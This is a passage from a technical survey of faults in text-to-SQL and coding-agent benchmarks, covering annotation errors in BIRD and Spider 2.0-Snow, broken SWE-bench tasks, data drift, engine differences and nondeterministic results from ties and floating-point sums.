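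Other questions have more than one right answer. One BIRD question about a trading card game is "How many of the banned cards are white border?" The reference query joins two tables and counts the resulting rows, in which a card can appear several times, and gets 258. Counting each card once gives 89. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, consider both readings valid. All four models they tested answered 89, which BIRD's scoring marks as wrong.

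Tests can also require details that the task description leaves out. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a date widget in Django crashes when someone submits an extremely large year. The only requirement in the issue is to stop the crash, but the test requires the widget to return the exact string "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values instead would stop the crash but fail the test. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that such a fix would be reasonable, as the widget already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates.

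### Errors in BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow

Jin and colleagues audited both benchmarks, then extended the work in a longer paper, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026). For that paper, they built an agent on OpenAI's o3 model that reviews one example at a time. It runs its own queries on the database to check parts of the reference, then writes a report on any errors it finds. Two team members independently checked every example the agent flagged, and the whole team discussed disagreements. They then looked for the same mistakes in other examples from the same database, and for BIRD they added errors that the company Arcwise had found earlier.

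They found errors in 263 of the 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set. For Spider 2.0-Snow, they could check only the 121 examples with public reference queries, and found errors in 76 (62.8%). The shorter paper gives 66.1% for Spider 2.0-Snow because it used a version of the benchmark from before July 2025, when the maintainers reworded some ambiguous questions.

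The most common fault, in 58% of the faulty examples in both benchmarks, was a reference query based on a misunderstanding of the data. One BIRD database records who wrote and who edited each forum post in separate tables, and several references look up the editors when the question is about the author. Some references contradict the wording of the question, for example by including boundary values that it excludes. Others get the subject matter wrong. In Formula 1, a driver listed as "+1 Lap" finished one lap behind the winner, but some references treat such drivers as not having finished.

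The remaining fault is ambiguity, which affects 78 of the 263 faulty examples in BIRD Mini-Dev. The 52.8% includes these examples, so it is not the share of wrong reference queries. It is also not the share of wrong scores, because a faulty query can still return the right result on the benchmark's data.

Other audits of BIRD report very different error rates. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier audits that found errors in 7% and 50% of the development set, and its own check of 200 random examples found errors in 34%. Its two annotators initially agreed on 86% of a larger set that included these examples (Cohen's kappa of about 0.73), so even people who know SQL well often disagree about whether a reference is right. *SALUS* also presents an automatic detector that compares the reference with queries from four language models. From the detector's output, it estimates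 error rates of 37% for BIRD's development set and 27% for Spider's.

The estimates differ partly because the audits count different things as errors. For example, one BIRD question is "Who is the tallest superhero?", and two heroes tie, but the reference returns only one of them. Xu and colleagues treat this as a question with two valid readings, while other auditors classify references that drop tied rows as wrong. The exact error rate is uncertain, but all of these estimates except the 7% figure are much larger than the gaps of one to three points between the leading systems on BIRD.

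### Rescoring 16 systems on corrected examples

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu took 100 random examples from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 in which they found errors. They changed the reference query in 41, the question in 19 and the accompanying hint in 17. For six examples they also added data to the database, because a wrong query would otherwise have returned the right result. They then ran the original and the corrected examples through all 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce.

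Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. On average, the corrections changed the verdict on about a quarter of each system's answers, 16.4 from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Some systems moved a long way in the ranking.

| System | Rank on original examples | Rank on corrected examples | Relative change in execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) | +31% |
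| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) | +27% |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 | +29% |
| GSR | 4 | 13 | +3% |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 | −3% |

CHESS went from 62% to 81%. Some of that gain could come from clearer questions, but for 12 of the answers that became right, Jin and Zhu had changed only the reference. In 11 of these, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected reference, so it had been falsely rejected.

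A wrong reference can also cause false accepts. OpenSearch-SQL lost credit on six examples in which only the reference had changed. In four of them, the system and the human annotator had both left out the keyword `DISTINCT`, so their queries counted some items more than once. The original benchmark had marked the system's queries correct because they matched the annotator's faulty ones.

Models trained on such references also learn the errors. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* reports that a model trained on uncorrected BIRD data used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it.

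The ranking changed substantially after the examples were corrected. Jin and Zhu measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the original 100 examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was reasonably representative. Its correlation with the ranking on the corrected examples was only 0.32, too low to rule out chance with 16 systems. Each of the 100 examples counts for one percentage point, so a few debatable corrections could move a system several places, but they are unlikely to explain a gain of 19 points. Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating errors at their estimated rate of 37%. They found that systems within about 5 points of each other on the development set were statistically indistinguishable, and that the top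 system could not be reliably separated from the next 20.

### The cost of correcting references

Running the review agent cost Jin and Zhu $0.44 per example on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider 2.0-Snow. At the BIRD price, reviewing that benchmark's whole development set would cost less than $700. Most of the expense is the human work that follows. About one in six of the examples the agent flagged in BIRD Mini-Dev had no confirmed error.

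The agent may also miss many errors. It found 86% of the errors that Arcwise had reported in BIRD Mini-Dev, but when the same team used an o3 reviewer on BIRD's training data, it found only 24.5% of the errors that human experts identified. The experts used a detailed checklist that covered ties, duplicates and missing values, which may explain part of the difference. The missed errors suggest that the 52.8% could be too low, since the audit of Mini-Dev did not include a full manual review of the examples that the agent had passed.

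The corrected training set, BIRD-Platinum, has about 2,500 examples. One expert examined each example before reading the model's report and drafted a correction, which a second expert checked independently. Some examples needed four rounds. The second expert rejected 16.2% of the first corrections, so a benchmark corrected by one person would probably contain many new errors. The team corrected at least one error in 61% of the examples and discarded another 1.5% because the database could not answer the question.

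BIRD's maintainers released a revised development set in November 2025, after a review by five PhD students and engineers from industry. The revised set still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found in their random sample.

Correcting only the reference queries takes less work than a full correction, but gives a different ranking. Jin and Zhu also rescored the systems on a version of the benchmark in which people had repaired the SQL but left the questions and hints unchanged. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from the full correction. If a question is ambiguous, rewriting its reference query only changes which of the valid answers the benchmark accepts.

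### Accepting several answers or marking ambiguous questions

Xu and colleagues measured how much ambiguity affects scores on BIRD. They found 664 questions in the development set that leave open a choice, such as whether to count rows or distinct items. Where the other reading made sense, they edited the reference to use it, and the answer changed for 156 questions, a tenth of the development set. They then gave four models 137 of these questions and, checking by hand, found that the other reading was valid for 79. On those 79, accepting either reading raised the models' average accuracy from 25% to 57%.

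Those scores are for questions chosen because their interpretation matters. The change adds about 25 correct answers per model, or roughly 1.6 points on the whole development set. That is a small part of BIRD's total error, but enough to change the ranking of systems with similar scores.

References follow different conventions when a question leaves a choice open. When a question asks for an extreme value without saying how to handle ties, the references written specifically for Spider return a single row more than 90% of the time. Spider also includes questions from two older datasets, on geography and restaurants, whose references return a single row in only 21 of 247 cases. A model that has learned one convention therefore loses marks on questions from the other source.

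Benchmarks can avoid some of these rejections by changing the comparison. For questions such as "list any two papers by this author", BIRD-Platinum stores all the papers and accepts any two. Other rejected answers differ from the reference only in presentation. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right? (2026)* notes that BIRD's rule rejects 0.83 when the reference has 83%.

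When the readings differ in substance, someone has to write and check a reference for each. This is slow, and automatic suggestions still need checking, since Xu and colleagues rejected 58 of their 137 candidates. Accepting both readings also gives full marks to a system that silently picks one, even if the user meant the other.

Some benchmarks therefore mark questions as ambiguous and expect a system to return every reading. One of them, AMBROSIA, has about 1,000 ambiguous questions and 2,000 readings in its test set, according to *Disambiguate First, Parse Later (2025)*. In *ARCS (2026)*, annotators list the possible readings of each ambiguous phrase and write a query for every combination, so two phrases with three readings each need nine queries.

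This stricter requirement reveals a weakness that ordinary execution accuracy cannot detect. Xu and colleagues wrote 204 ambiguous requests, each with a clear version for each of its two readings. When a model answered both clear versions correctly, it returned both answers to the ambiguous request only 15% to 58% of the time, depending on the model.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Because SWE-bench and its successors use the developers' own tests, a patch can fail for not making the same choices as the developers' fix.

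OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts screen out unfair tasks. In February 2026 it published a new audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities (2026)*. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. In another, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three although the description mentions only one. The 138 tasks were unusually hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark should be lower. The faulty tasks the audit found make up about 16% of the full 500.

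OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead. This newer benchmark has longer tasks, and its descriptions list requirements meant to give models the details that the tests check. The day after the recommendation, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 of its tasks, done with Claude's help. In one task, the project's developers had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark contains the earlier tests. A correct patch evaluates "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" as true, but the test expects false.

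OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports the results. An automatic filter examined the descriptions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, agents based on its Codex system inspected the project's code, ran the tests and studied why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before looking at the automatic analysis and passing disagreements on for further review.

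The agents and researchers judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any faults in those tasks.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- overly strict tests, which require a particular implementation that the description does not mention;
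- underspecified prompts, which leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer;
- low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature;
- misleading prompts, which point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Unlike the other faults, low-coverage tests cause false accepts, because they let incomplete patches pass. The two reviews also differed most on this fault. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Since some of the faults raise scores, "30% broken" doesn't mean that scores are 30 points too low.

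The other broken tasks are not all impossible either. The engineers found about 25% of the benchmark broken, not counting tasks with low-coverage tests. If no model could pass any of these, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but OpenAI reports that the best models had reached 80.3%. Models must sometimes produce the unstated details by following conventions in the surrounding code, by luck, or perhaps by remembering them. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from Django's release notes. So an over-strict test can favour a model that has seen the original fix over one that solves the problem independently.

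### Loosening over-strict tests

Aggarwal and Hu tried to find and repair these tests without a large panel of engineers. They prompted two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge whether every reasonable fix based on a task's description would pass its tests, and counted a task as over-strict only if both answered no. On tasks with known labels, this method caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro, so Pro's lists of requirements evidently had not solved the problem. The 35% is less certain because the error rate for sound tasks was measured only on Verified.

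They then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests in Verified. They kept a loosened test only if the unrepaired code still failed it and the developers' fix and previously successful patches still passed it. The top 30 leaderboard entries included 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61% of these patches now passed.

Some of these patches may still be wrong, because any weaker test lets more patches through. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tasks then passed. Most of the newly passing patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered. One loosened test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, accepts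 any absolute path containing "pylint", including wrong ones such as `/tmp/pylint`.

Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each entry, or 7 to 12 percentage points, and change the rank of 28 of the 30 entries by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu regard these gains as an upper limit. The stronger tests in SWE-ABS lowered scores instead. A benchmark that applies only one of these repairs will shift scores in one direction and may not make the ranking more accurate.

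## Data and environments that change after the answer is recorded

An expected result can be right on the day someone records it and wrong a month later, even if nobody edits the question or the reference. Suppose a benchmark's authors run the reference q at time $t_0$ and store the result. An evaluator runs a generated query $\hat{q}$ at a later time $t_1$ and marks it correct if

$$R(\hat{q}, D_{t_1}) \equiv R(q, D_{t_0})$$

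If the data change in a way that affects the answer, which is called data drift, even an exact copy of the reference program fails. The original Spider and BIRD distribute their databases as files, so everyone who scores a system on them uses the same rows. In benchmarks that run on a cloud service or let programs use the internet, both the data and the environment may change.

| Cause | What has changed | Effect on correct code | Can rerunning the reference supply a new answer? |
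|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Rows, values or formats in the database | Its result no longer matches the stored one | Usually |
| Revoked data | The publisher has withdrawn access | It stops with an error | No |
| Engine differences | The database system (the engine) is not the one the reference was written for | It returns something different, runs too slowly or has no equivalent | Only after someone translates the reference |
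| Dependency changes | A package, web service or web page that a program relies on | It may crash, or a test may give the wrong verdict | Often not, because the reference can break too |

Rerunning the reference query also helps diagnose a mismatch. If the reference no longer returns its stored result on the same engine, the data have probably changed. If it still returns that result and the generated query returns something else, drift did not cause the mismatch.

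### The 32 mismatches on Spider 2.0-Snow

Spider 2.0-Snow uses cloud databases and stored results, so it can have the first three problems. XLANG Lab lists tables that change daily as a feature of Spider 2.0. Many questions have more than one stored result, with 1,544 results in all, and the official script accepts a match with any of that question's results. According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), each question began with a single reference query, and the maintainers kept updating the evaluation as other teams found different valid answers.

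For *Spider2 Under the Microscope* (2026), Emergence AI examined by hand all 32 results from its evaluation that did not exactly match a stored answer. It attributed 20 to data drift, 5 to engine differences and 3 to databases that were no longer available. The other 4 were errors in the query, including one with hardcoded values.

Some of the drift is tiny. A count of the oldest female users of an online shop was 465 in the stored result and 467 when the company ran its query. A total in a cancer genetics database had gone from 3,373 to 3,377. In another case, the place identifiers had changed format, so every row differed from the stored answer although the places might be the same. The unavailable data included a map of the Netherlands, which is needed for two questions about buildings and roads. Its publisher revoked access, so any query on it now returns an error.

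The share of mismatches caused by the benchmark, 28 of 32, depends heavily on which system was tested. Emergence AI develops systems that answer questions about data, and the one tested here apparently matched the stored answer on the other 515 questions. When a system makes few mistakes of its own, most of its remaining failures come from the benchmark. Spider-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet scores 25.78%, so it fails about 406 questions, and the 28 faults would explain only 7% of those failures even if all of them affected it. The share of all questions affected is more informative, and for drift it is 20 of 547, or 3.7%.

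The company also had an interest in blaming the benchmark, and its explanations are hard to check. Only 2 of the 20 drift cases had a public reference query that anyone could rerun. In the other 18, the evidence is that the company's query didn't return the stored result, which would also happen if the query were subtly wrong. Fifteen of the 20 cases use public datasets from Google's BigQuery. Spider 2.0-Snow uses copies of these on Snowflake, which change only when someone refreshes them, and the company doesn't show that anyone did. The stored answers may instead come from an earlier state of the BigQuery data, which would still be a fault in the benchmark, but the company doesn't show that either.

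A few of the drift labels look doubtful. One revenue figure went from 4,659.15 to 32,785.17, a sevenfold change that a different reading of the question could also produce. In another case, only the order of the rows changed. In a third, an Ethereum balance changed sign, and EmergenceAI acknowledges in its documentation that the direction of a calculation, rather than drift, may be the cause.

It is also surprising that none of the 32 mismatches was attributed to a faulty reference, since Jin and Zhu found errors in most of the public references. This may be because a faulty query can return the right result, and the benchmark accepts several answers to many questions. But the developers may also have had access to the stored answers while building the system, since XLANG Lab released them for self-evaluation in December 2024.

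### Why a second stored answer fails

Accepting 467 as well as 465 for the user count lets a correct query pass only until the count changes again. If it rises to 471 next month, a correct query fails, while a wrong query that happens to return 465 or 467 passes. Adding each new count to the accepted answers would leave the benchmark accepting more and more outdated ones.

EmergenceAI added new answers while building Spider2-E but later removed them because the data kept changing. The original benchmark's three stored answers to a question about flood insurance claims already disagreed on the 2012 total, at roughly 492.83, 492.84 and 492.89 million, and none exactly matched the live data.

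Spider2-E instead deletes all 20 questions that the company attributed to drift and the 3 with unavailable data, leaving 524 of the original 547. This removes the known false rejections, but the remaining questions still run on live Snowflake, and more of them could drift. The deletions also make the benchmark slightly less representative of work with changing data.

One reference would have gone out of date even if its data had never changed. It calculates the ages of members in a San Francisco database from the current year, roughly like this:

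```sql
-- original reference, simplified
EXTRACT(YEAR FROM CURRENT_DATE) - birth_year

-- Spider2-E's replacement, simplified
2025 - birth_year
```

The original reference adds a year to everyone's age each January, while the stored ages remain those of 2025. Spider2-E fixes the year at 2025 so that the reference reproduces the stored result, but the company left the wording of all the questions unchanged. Unless this question states the year, a model that reasonably calculates ages from today's date still fails.

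### Queries that depend on the engine

Many of the queries in Spider 2.0-Snow were written for BigQuery, and some parts of them don't work the same way in Snowflake. One query calculates the p-value of a correlation with a BigQuery function that Snowflake lacks. Another turns a whole record into text, from which the two engines produce different identifiers. A third tests which ports lie in the path of a storm, and each engine returns a different port because they handle geometry differently.

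A second stored answer makes more sense for these differences, because an engine's behaviour does not normally change from week to week. EmergenceAI added one for each of the five questions, but it took the new answers from its own agent's queries, so Spider2-E treats the company's system as correct by definition on these questions. For one question, about overtakes in Formula 1, the original stored answer has 28 where the agent's query returned 20. The company attributes the gap to rounding at a boundary, but that is a large gap for rounding to cause, and an independent reviewer should check it before anyone relies on the new answer.

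Two of the additions also have practical problems. The question about correlations uses the cancer genetics database where the company reported drift, so its new answer could go out of date too. Another question requires a query that ran for about 258 seconds, but the default Snowflake setup for participants stops queries after 120 seconds. A system that writes the same query will fail unless the evaluator raises the time limit.

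If a correct system cannot match the stored answer to any of the 23 deleted questions, its highest possible score on the original benchmark is 524/547, or 95.8%. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) reports that the best score had reached 96.7%, or 529 questions, by 24 September 2026, so the leading system must have matched at least five of those 23 stored answers. The score alone doesn't show why. The system might have run before some of the data changed, or the maintainers might have updated the answers. The system could also have reproduced answers that were already public, or some of the company's drift labels could be wrong.

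### The maintainers' own changes

Spider 2.0 has also changed because its maintainers revised it. In January 2025, XLANG Lab directed users to a log of changes to individual examples and warned that leaderboard results would change. That July, it reworded ambiguous questions and kept the previous file under another name. By Jin and Zhu's count, the rewording changed 71 of the 121 questions with public references. In October, the maintainers repaired the evaluation scripts and rescored the affected systems. In November, they apologised for login failures that followed changes to Snowflake's password and authentication rules. These failures could stop an evaluation before any query ran. XLANG Lab did not mention drifted data in any of these announcements.

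XLANG Lab warns on its leaderboard that scores "may change slightly over time", but at least one has changed by 17.55 points. *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (2025) reports that its system scored 35.28% on Spider 2.0-Snow under the old script and 52.83% after a major revision. This difference, which came from scoring, is far larger than the share of questions that Emergence AI attributed to drift. Comparing two scores on this benchmark therefore requires knowing the versions of the questions, stored answers and script, as well as the run date.

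### Software that changes under a program

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands, such as setting up a web server or recovering an archive's password. Tests then check what the agent has done. Each task has a Docker image, a packaged environment with its software already installed. The Terminal-Bench (2026) team fixed these images at one version to make results reproducible. But the tasks have internet access, so a package or website that the agent or the reference solution uses can still change.

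Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench. They used user reports, records of earlier runs, and reviews by AI agents. The agents could propose repairs, but a maintainer had to approve them before they were applied. The corrected version is Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Of the 28 defective tasks, 12 had drifted because of changes outside the benchmark. In 16, the instructions did not match the tests, the same kind of fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Eight had unsuitable environments, mostly with too little time or memory for a correct solution to finish reliably. Eight tasks had two kinds of defect, so the counts add up to more than 28.

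Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a language model paired with a program that lets it use tools, on both versions. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained the most, about 12 points, and rose three places in the ranking. Most gains were much smaller. On the line they fitted to the results, a score of 50% on the old version corresponds to about 54% on the new one, and the two weakest agents scored lower than before. The rankings were almost the same (Spearman correlation 0.958). The corrections to BIRD changed its ranking far more, but they also altered nearly half the sampled examples, compared with less than a third of the tasks here.

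The pass rates for individual tasks, averaged within each group, make it possible to separate drift from the other defects.

| Defects in the task | Tasks | Mean pass rate, version 2.0 | Mean pass rate, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 8 | 44.8% | 40.2% |
| Drift and mismatched tests | 4 | 37.5% | 54.6% |
| Mismatched tests only | 8 | 31.0% | 57.3% |
| Unsuitable environment only | 4 | 35.8% | 40.8% |
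| Unsuitable environment and mismatched tests | 4 | 17.5% | 46.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from tasks with mismatched tests. Pass rates fell slightly on the eight tasks where drift was the only problem repaired. In five of those eight, the maintainers had to repair only the reference solution, which an agent doesn't have to follow. If an old package has disappeared, the agent can install another version or solve the task differently, so a broken reference need not lower its score. In Spider 2.0-Snow, by contrast, queries are scored against the stored answer, so a correct query fails if that answer is out of date.

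Drift can also raise scores. In the task `overfull-hbox`, a broken build left the tests with no reference for checking the output, so they accepted wrong solutions. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. This task accounts for nearly half of the fall in the drift-only group, and the small changes in the other tasks could be due to chance.

Drift is hard to recognise by reading a task. When Buchanan and colleagues compared labels from several inexpensive models, Cohen's kappa was about 0.6 for each of the other two categories but only 0.21 to 0.41 for drift. They therefore rely on rerunning the reference solution, which fails when something it depends on has changed. Even people closely involved counted differently. The maintainers' May 2026 announcement lists nine tasks with changed dependencies, and the later paper lists twelve.

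Time limits affect the results even when the software stays the same. With GPT 5.4, OpenAI's Codex agent scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard agent, but most of the gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long, because Terminus-2 had mostly been slower rather than less capable. Anyone who wants to reproduce a score needs to keep the time and memory limits as well as the files.

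### Frozen copies and numbered versions

The most direct protection against drift is a snapshot, a copy of the data that nobody updates. Emergence AI recommends keeping one and recording the engine and the date of the run. This would be difficult for Spider 2.0 because its databases reach terabytes, and some belong to publishers who can withdraw them and may not allow permanent copies. A snapshot on a cloud service would still depend on that service's engine and login rules. Moving everything to files and a local engine would remove that dependence, but someone would have to translate the queries, which could introduce new differences between engines.

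Another option is to keep the live data and run the reference query alongside each generated query. Both then read the same rows, so the change from 465 users to 467 does not cause a mismatch. This requires a working reference query for every question, which outside evaluators of Spider 2.0-Snow do not have. It also fails when a table keeps only recent records. Once the table has dropped the period in the question, the reference query returns nothing, and so does almost any wrong query about the same period. Systems tested in different months would also run on different data, so their scores would not be strictly comparable.

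Snapshots make scores comparable, but they leave out part of the work of using a real company's data, such as noticing that a table is obsolete or that two systems disagree. Tomitsuka and colleagues, at the data-analysis company TextQL, left such problems out of Argo-Bench, a simulated food delivery business with 235 tables, so that each task would have one clear answer. The three consultants who helped design the database considered the absence of these problems the biggest difference from their customers' systems. A high score on clean, fixed data is therefore weak evidence that a system can handle an old and changing database.

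A fixed dataset can still represent the passage of time. In 99 of Argo-Bench's 210 tasks, the agent sees records only up to a certain month, as an analyst would at that time, and the forecasting tasks score its predictions against later months. A fixed date would also solve the problem with ages in Spider 2.0-Snow, if the question included the date to treat as today.

Fixed answers are easier to memorise, however, especially if they are public. Tomitsuka and colleagues released one simulated business and withheld another, with different customers and answers, for official scoring. A simulation can generate a second business from the same rules, but a benchmark built on real records would need to hold some of them back.

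Even a frozen benchmark needs corrections, and numbered versions show which scores each correction affects. Keeping the old versions also preserves evidence of errors that would be lost if maintainers silently replaced the file. Zhou and colleagues compared BIRD's development set before and after its 2025 revision and found 475 changed reference queries. They kept the 109 whose question and hint were unchanged but whose old and new queries returned different results. On inspection, all 109 old queries were wrong.

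The Terminal-Bench team now uses three-part version numbers, as software often does. If the first number changes, evaluators must run the agents again because the tasks or their resources have changed. If the second changes, they can keep the agents' old work but must grade it again with the new tests. If only the third changes, old scores remain valid. Version 4.0 required new runs because it removed 8 tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task a time limit of eight hours.

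Rerunning models on a benchmark is expensive, which is an argument for releases that only fix faults. *every benchmark is broken*, a LessWrong post, proposed such a release for Terminal-Bench because models would have to repeat only the corrected tasks. For version 2.1, that meant repeating 28 tasks instead of 89.

The team's rules put pinning a dependency (fixing it at one version) in the third category, so old scores stay valid. This is safe if the dependency has not changed yet. If it has, agents tested before and after the change faced different conditions under the same version number, and pinning the dependency later does not make their scores comparable.

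## Code whose correct output varies from run to run

Even with frozen data and software, the same code can give different results. Execution accuracy then compares one possible output of the generated code with one possible output of the reference. If the reference produces output i with probability $p_i$, an exact copy of it, run independently, matches with probability

$$P(\text{match}) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

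When two employees tie and a query returns only one, which one it returns usually depends on details such as the physical order of the rows. The query may return the same employee for months and then switch after routine maintenance. Truly random selection is rare, but it would make the query fail half the time when scored against its own output from another run.

### Ties and row order

Suppose a new engineer, Gita, earns the same $72,000 as Ada, and a user asks for the best-paid employee.

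```sql
SELECT name FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 1
```

`LIMIT 1` keeps one row, and SQL does not specify which of the two. In a fixed database file, the same query normally returns the same person each time, but an equivalent query that reads the table differently may return the other.

In *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, Pourreza and Rafiei (2023) found 321 reference queries in BIRD's development set (21%) and 234 in Spider's (23%) whose form allows such ties, most of them with `LIMIT 1`. They then rewrote the `LIMIT 1` references to return every tied row, repaired some faulty grouping, and scored the rewritten set as if a model had produced it. The rewritten set scored 96.87% on BIRD and 92.3% on Spider. Most of the rewritten queries still matched, probably because the data contained no ties. They treat these scores as a loose upper limit on what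 a model can achieve, but a model that has learned to write `LIMIT 1` like the annotators would avoid the loss.

Grouped queries can have the same problem. If a query groups a table by country and also selects a language, SQLite returns one arbitrary language for a country that has several. The database system PostgreSQL rejects such queries. Pourreza and Rafiei found 51 among Spider's reference queries by moving the benchmark to PostgreSQL.

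*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) incidentally measured how often ties change a result. In the study, a Claude model looked for defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of web text for training language models. The model queried 26.5 million documents through a set of tools, and the researchers logged every call. They later repeated 147 of the calls on the same data. Of these, 139 returned identical results, 5 returned the same rows in a different order, and 3 returned different rows, all because `LIMIT` had cut through a group of tied rows. In one of those three, six web addresses were tied at the cutoff.

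A scorer that compares multisets would therefore have rejected 2% of these calls when checking them against their earlier results, and one that compares lists would have rejected 5%. The rates on a benchmark could be quite different, because an agent exploring a collection asks for many "top ten" lists.

The usual remedy is a total order, which means sorting by enough columns that no two rows can tie, for example `ORDER BY salary DESC, name`. Šuppa and colleagues added one to the tool that had produced two of the three differences, but they could not do the same for queries the agent writes itself. Benchmarks have the same problem with generated queries. A total order makes the reference query return Ada every time, but a generated query without the extra column may return Gita, an equally good answer.

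Some benchmarks exclude these questions instead. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ambiguous and unanswerable questions, discards a reference query if its `LIMIT` cuts through tied rows. It also runs each reference query with SQLite reading the tables in reverse, and discards the query if the returned rows change. This second check tries only two orders, so it can miss a faulty query. If the first and last rows for Switzerland both list German, the faulty grouped query could return German in both directions and pass, even though a row between them lists French.

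A custom checker can accept any valid answer without changing the question, as BIRD-Platinum does when a question asks for any two papers. But someone has to write a rule for each question, and a mistake in a rule creates new false accepts or false rejects.

A scorer can ignore row order by comparing results as multisets, but if it does this for every question, it accepts wrongly sorted answers. Renggli and colleagues found 24 reference queries in Spider's test data, about 1%, that sort their rows without a `LIMIT`, so the order is part of the answer. If the scorer compares lists for those questions, it rejects a correct query that returns tied rows in a different order from the reference. It could allow tied rows to swap places, but it needs the values used for sorting, and the result may not include them.

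### Floating-point sums

Databases often store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. In standard double precision, 10²⁰ + 1 − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding after the first addition drops the 1. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1.

The database blog boringSQL shows a sum changing between runs on a table of five million random readings. PostgreSQL split the sum among three processes, each of which took another block of rows whenever it was free, and then added their partial sums in the order they arrived. Three consecutive runs of the same query returned 2500519211.7874823, 2500519211.787477 and 2500519211.7874575. Google Cloud's *Aggregate functions* warns that floating-point averages are nondeterministic, and Teradata's *Comparison and Computation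 Inaccuracies* also attributes changing results to the order in which partial results arrive.

Evaluators usually handle this by accepting numbers within a set tolerance of the expected result. The three totals differ by about one part in 10¹⁴, so they would match even under a very strict tolerance. A loose tolerance lets wrong answers pass, since at a relative tolerance of 1%, a count of 465 would match a count of 467.

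Tolerances do not help when a tiny difference determines whether a row appears. Müller, Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible Floating-Point Aggregation in RDBMSs*, give the example of a query that keeps only groups whose sum is at least 1. A group whose sum is 0.9999999 in one run and 1 in the next appears only in the second result. They also ran PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by their links, on the same 900,000 pages in different orders, and 10 to 20 pages swapped places from one run to the next. Rounding to two decimal places before the comparison can also fail, since 0.83499999 and 0.83500001 become 0.83 and 0.84.

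Switching off parallel processing made the total in the boringSQL example repeatable, but it was still wrong by about 0.000013. A small error that never changes does little harm in scoring, but a correct query with a different structure from the reference may add the rows in a different order and get a different total. Exact decimal numbers avoid this problem for sums, though they make arithmetic slower and take more storage. Müller and colleagues instead designed a floating-point sum that gives the same bits in any order. Their simplest version made grouped sums 4 to 12 times slower, while an optimised version added as little as 2.7% to the total time of a query. An evaluator can use such sums only if the database supports them.

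### Random numbers and flaky tests

Some tasks call for unpredictable output, such as writing a function that picks a raffle winner from a list of names. Fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, makes each program repeatable. But two correct programs can still choose different winners with the same seed if, for example, one picks a name directly and the other shuffles the list and takes the first name.

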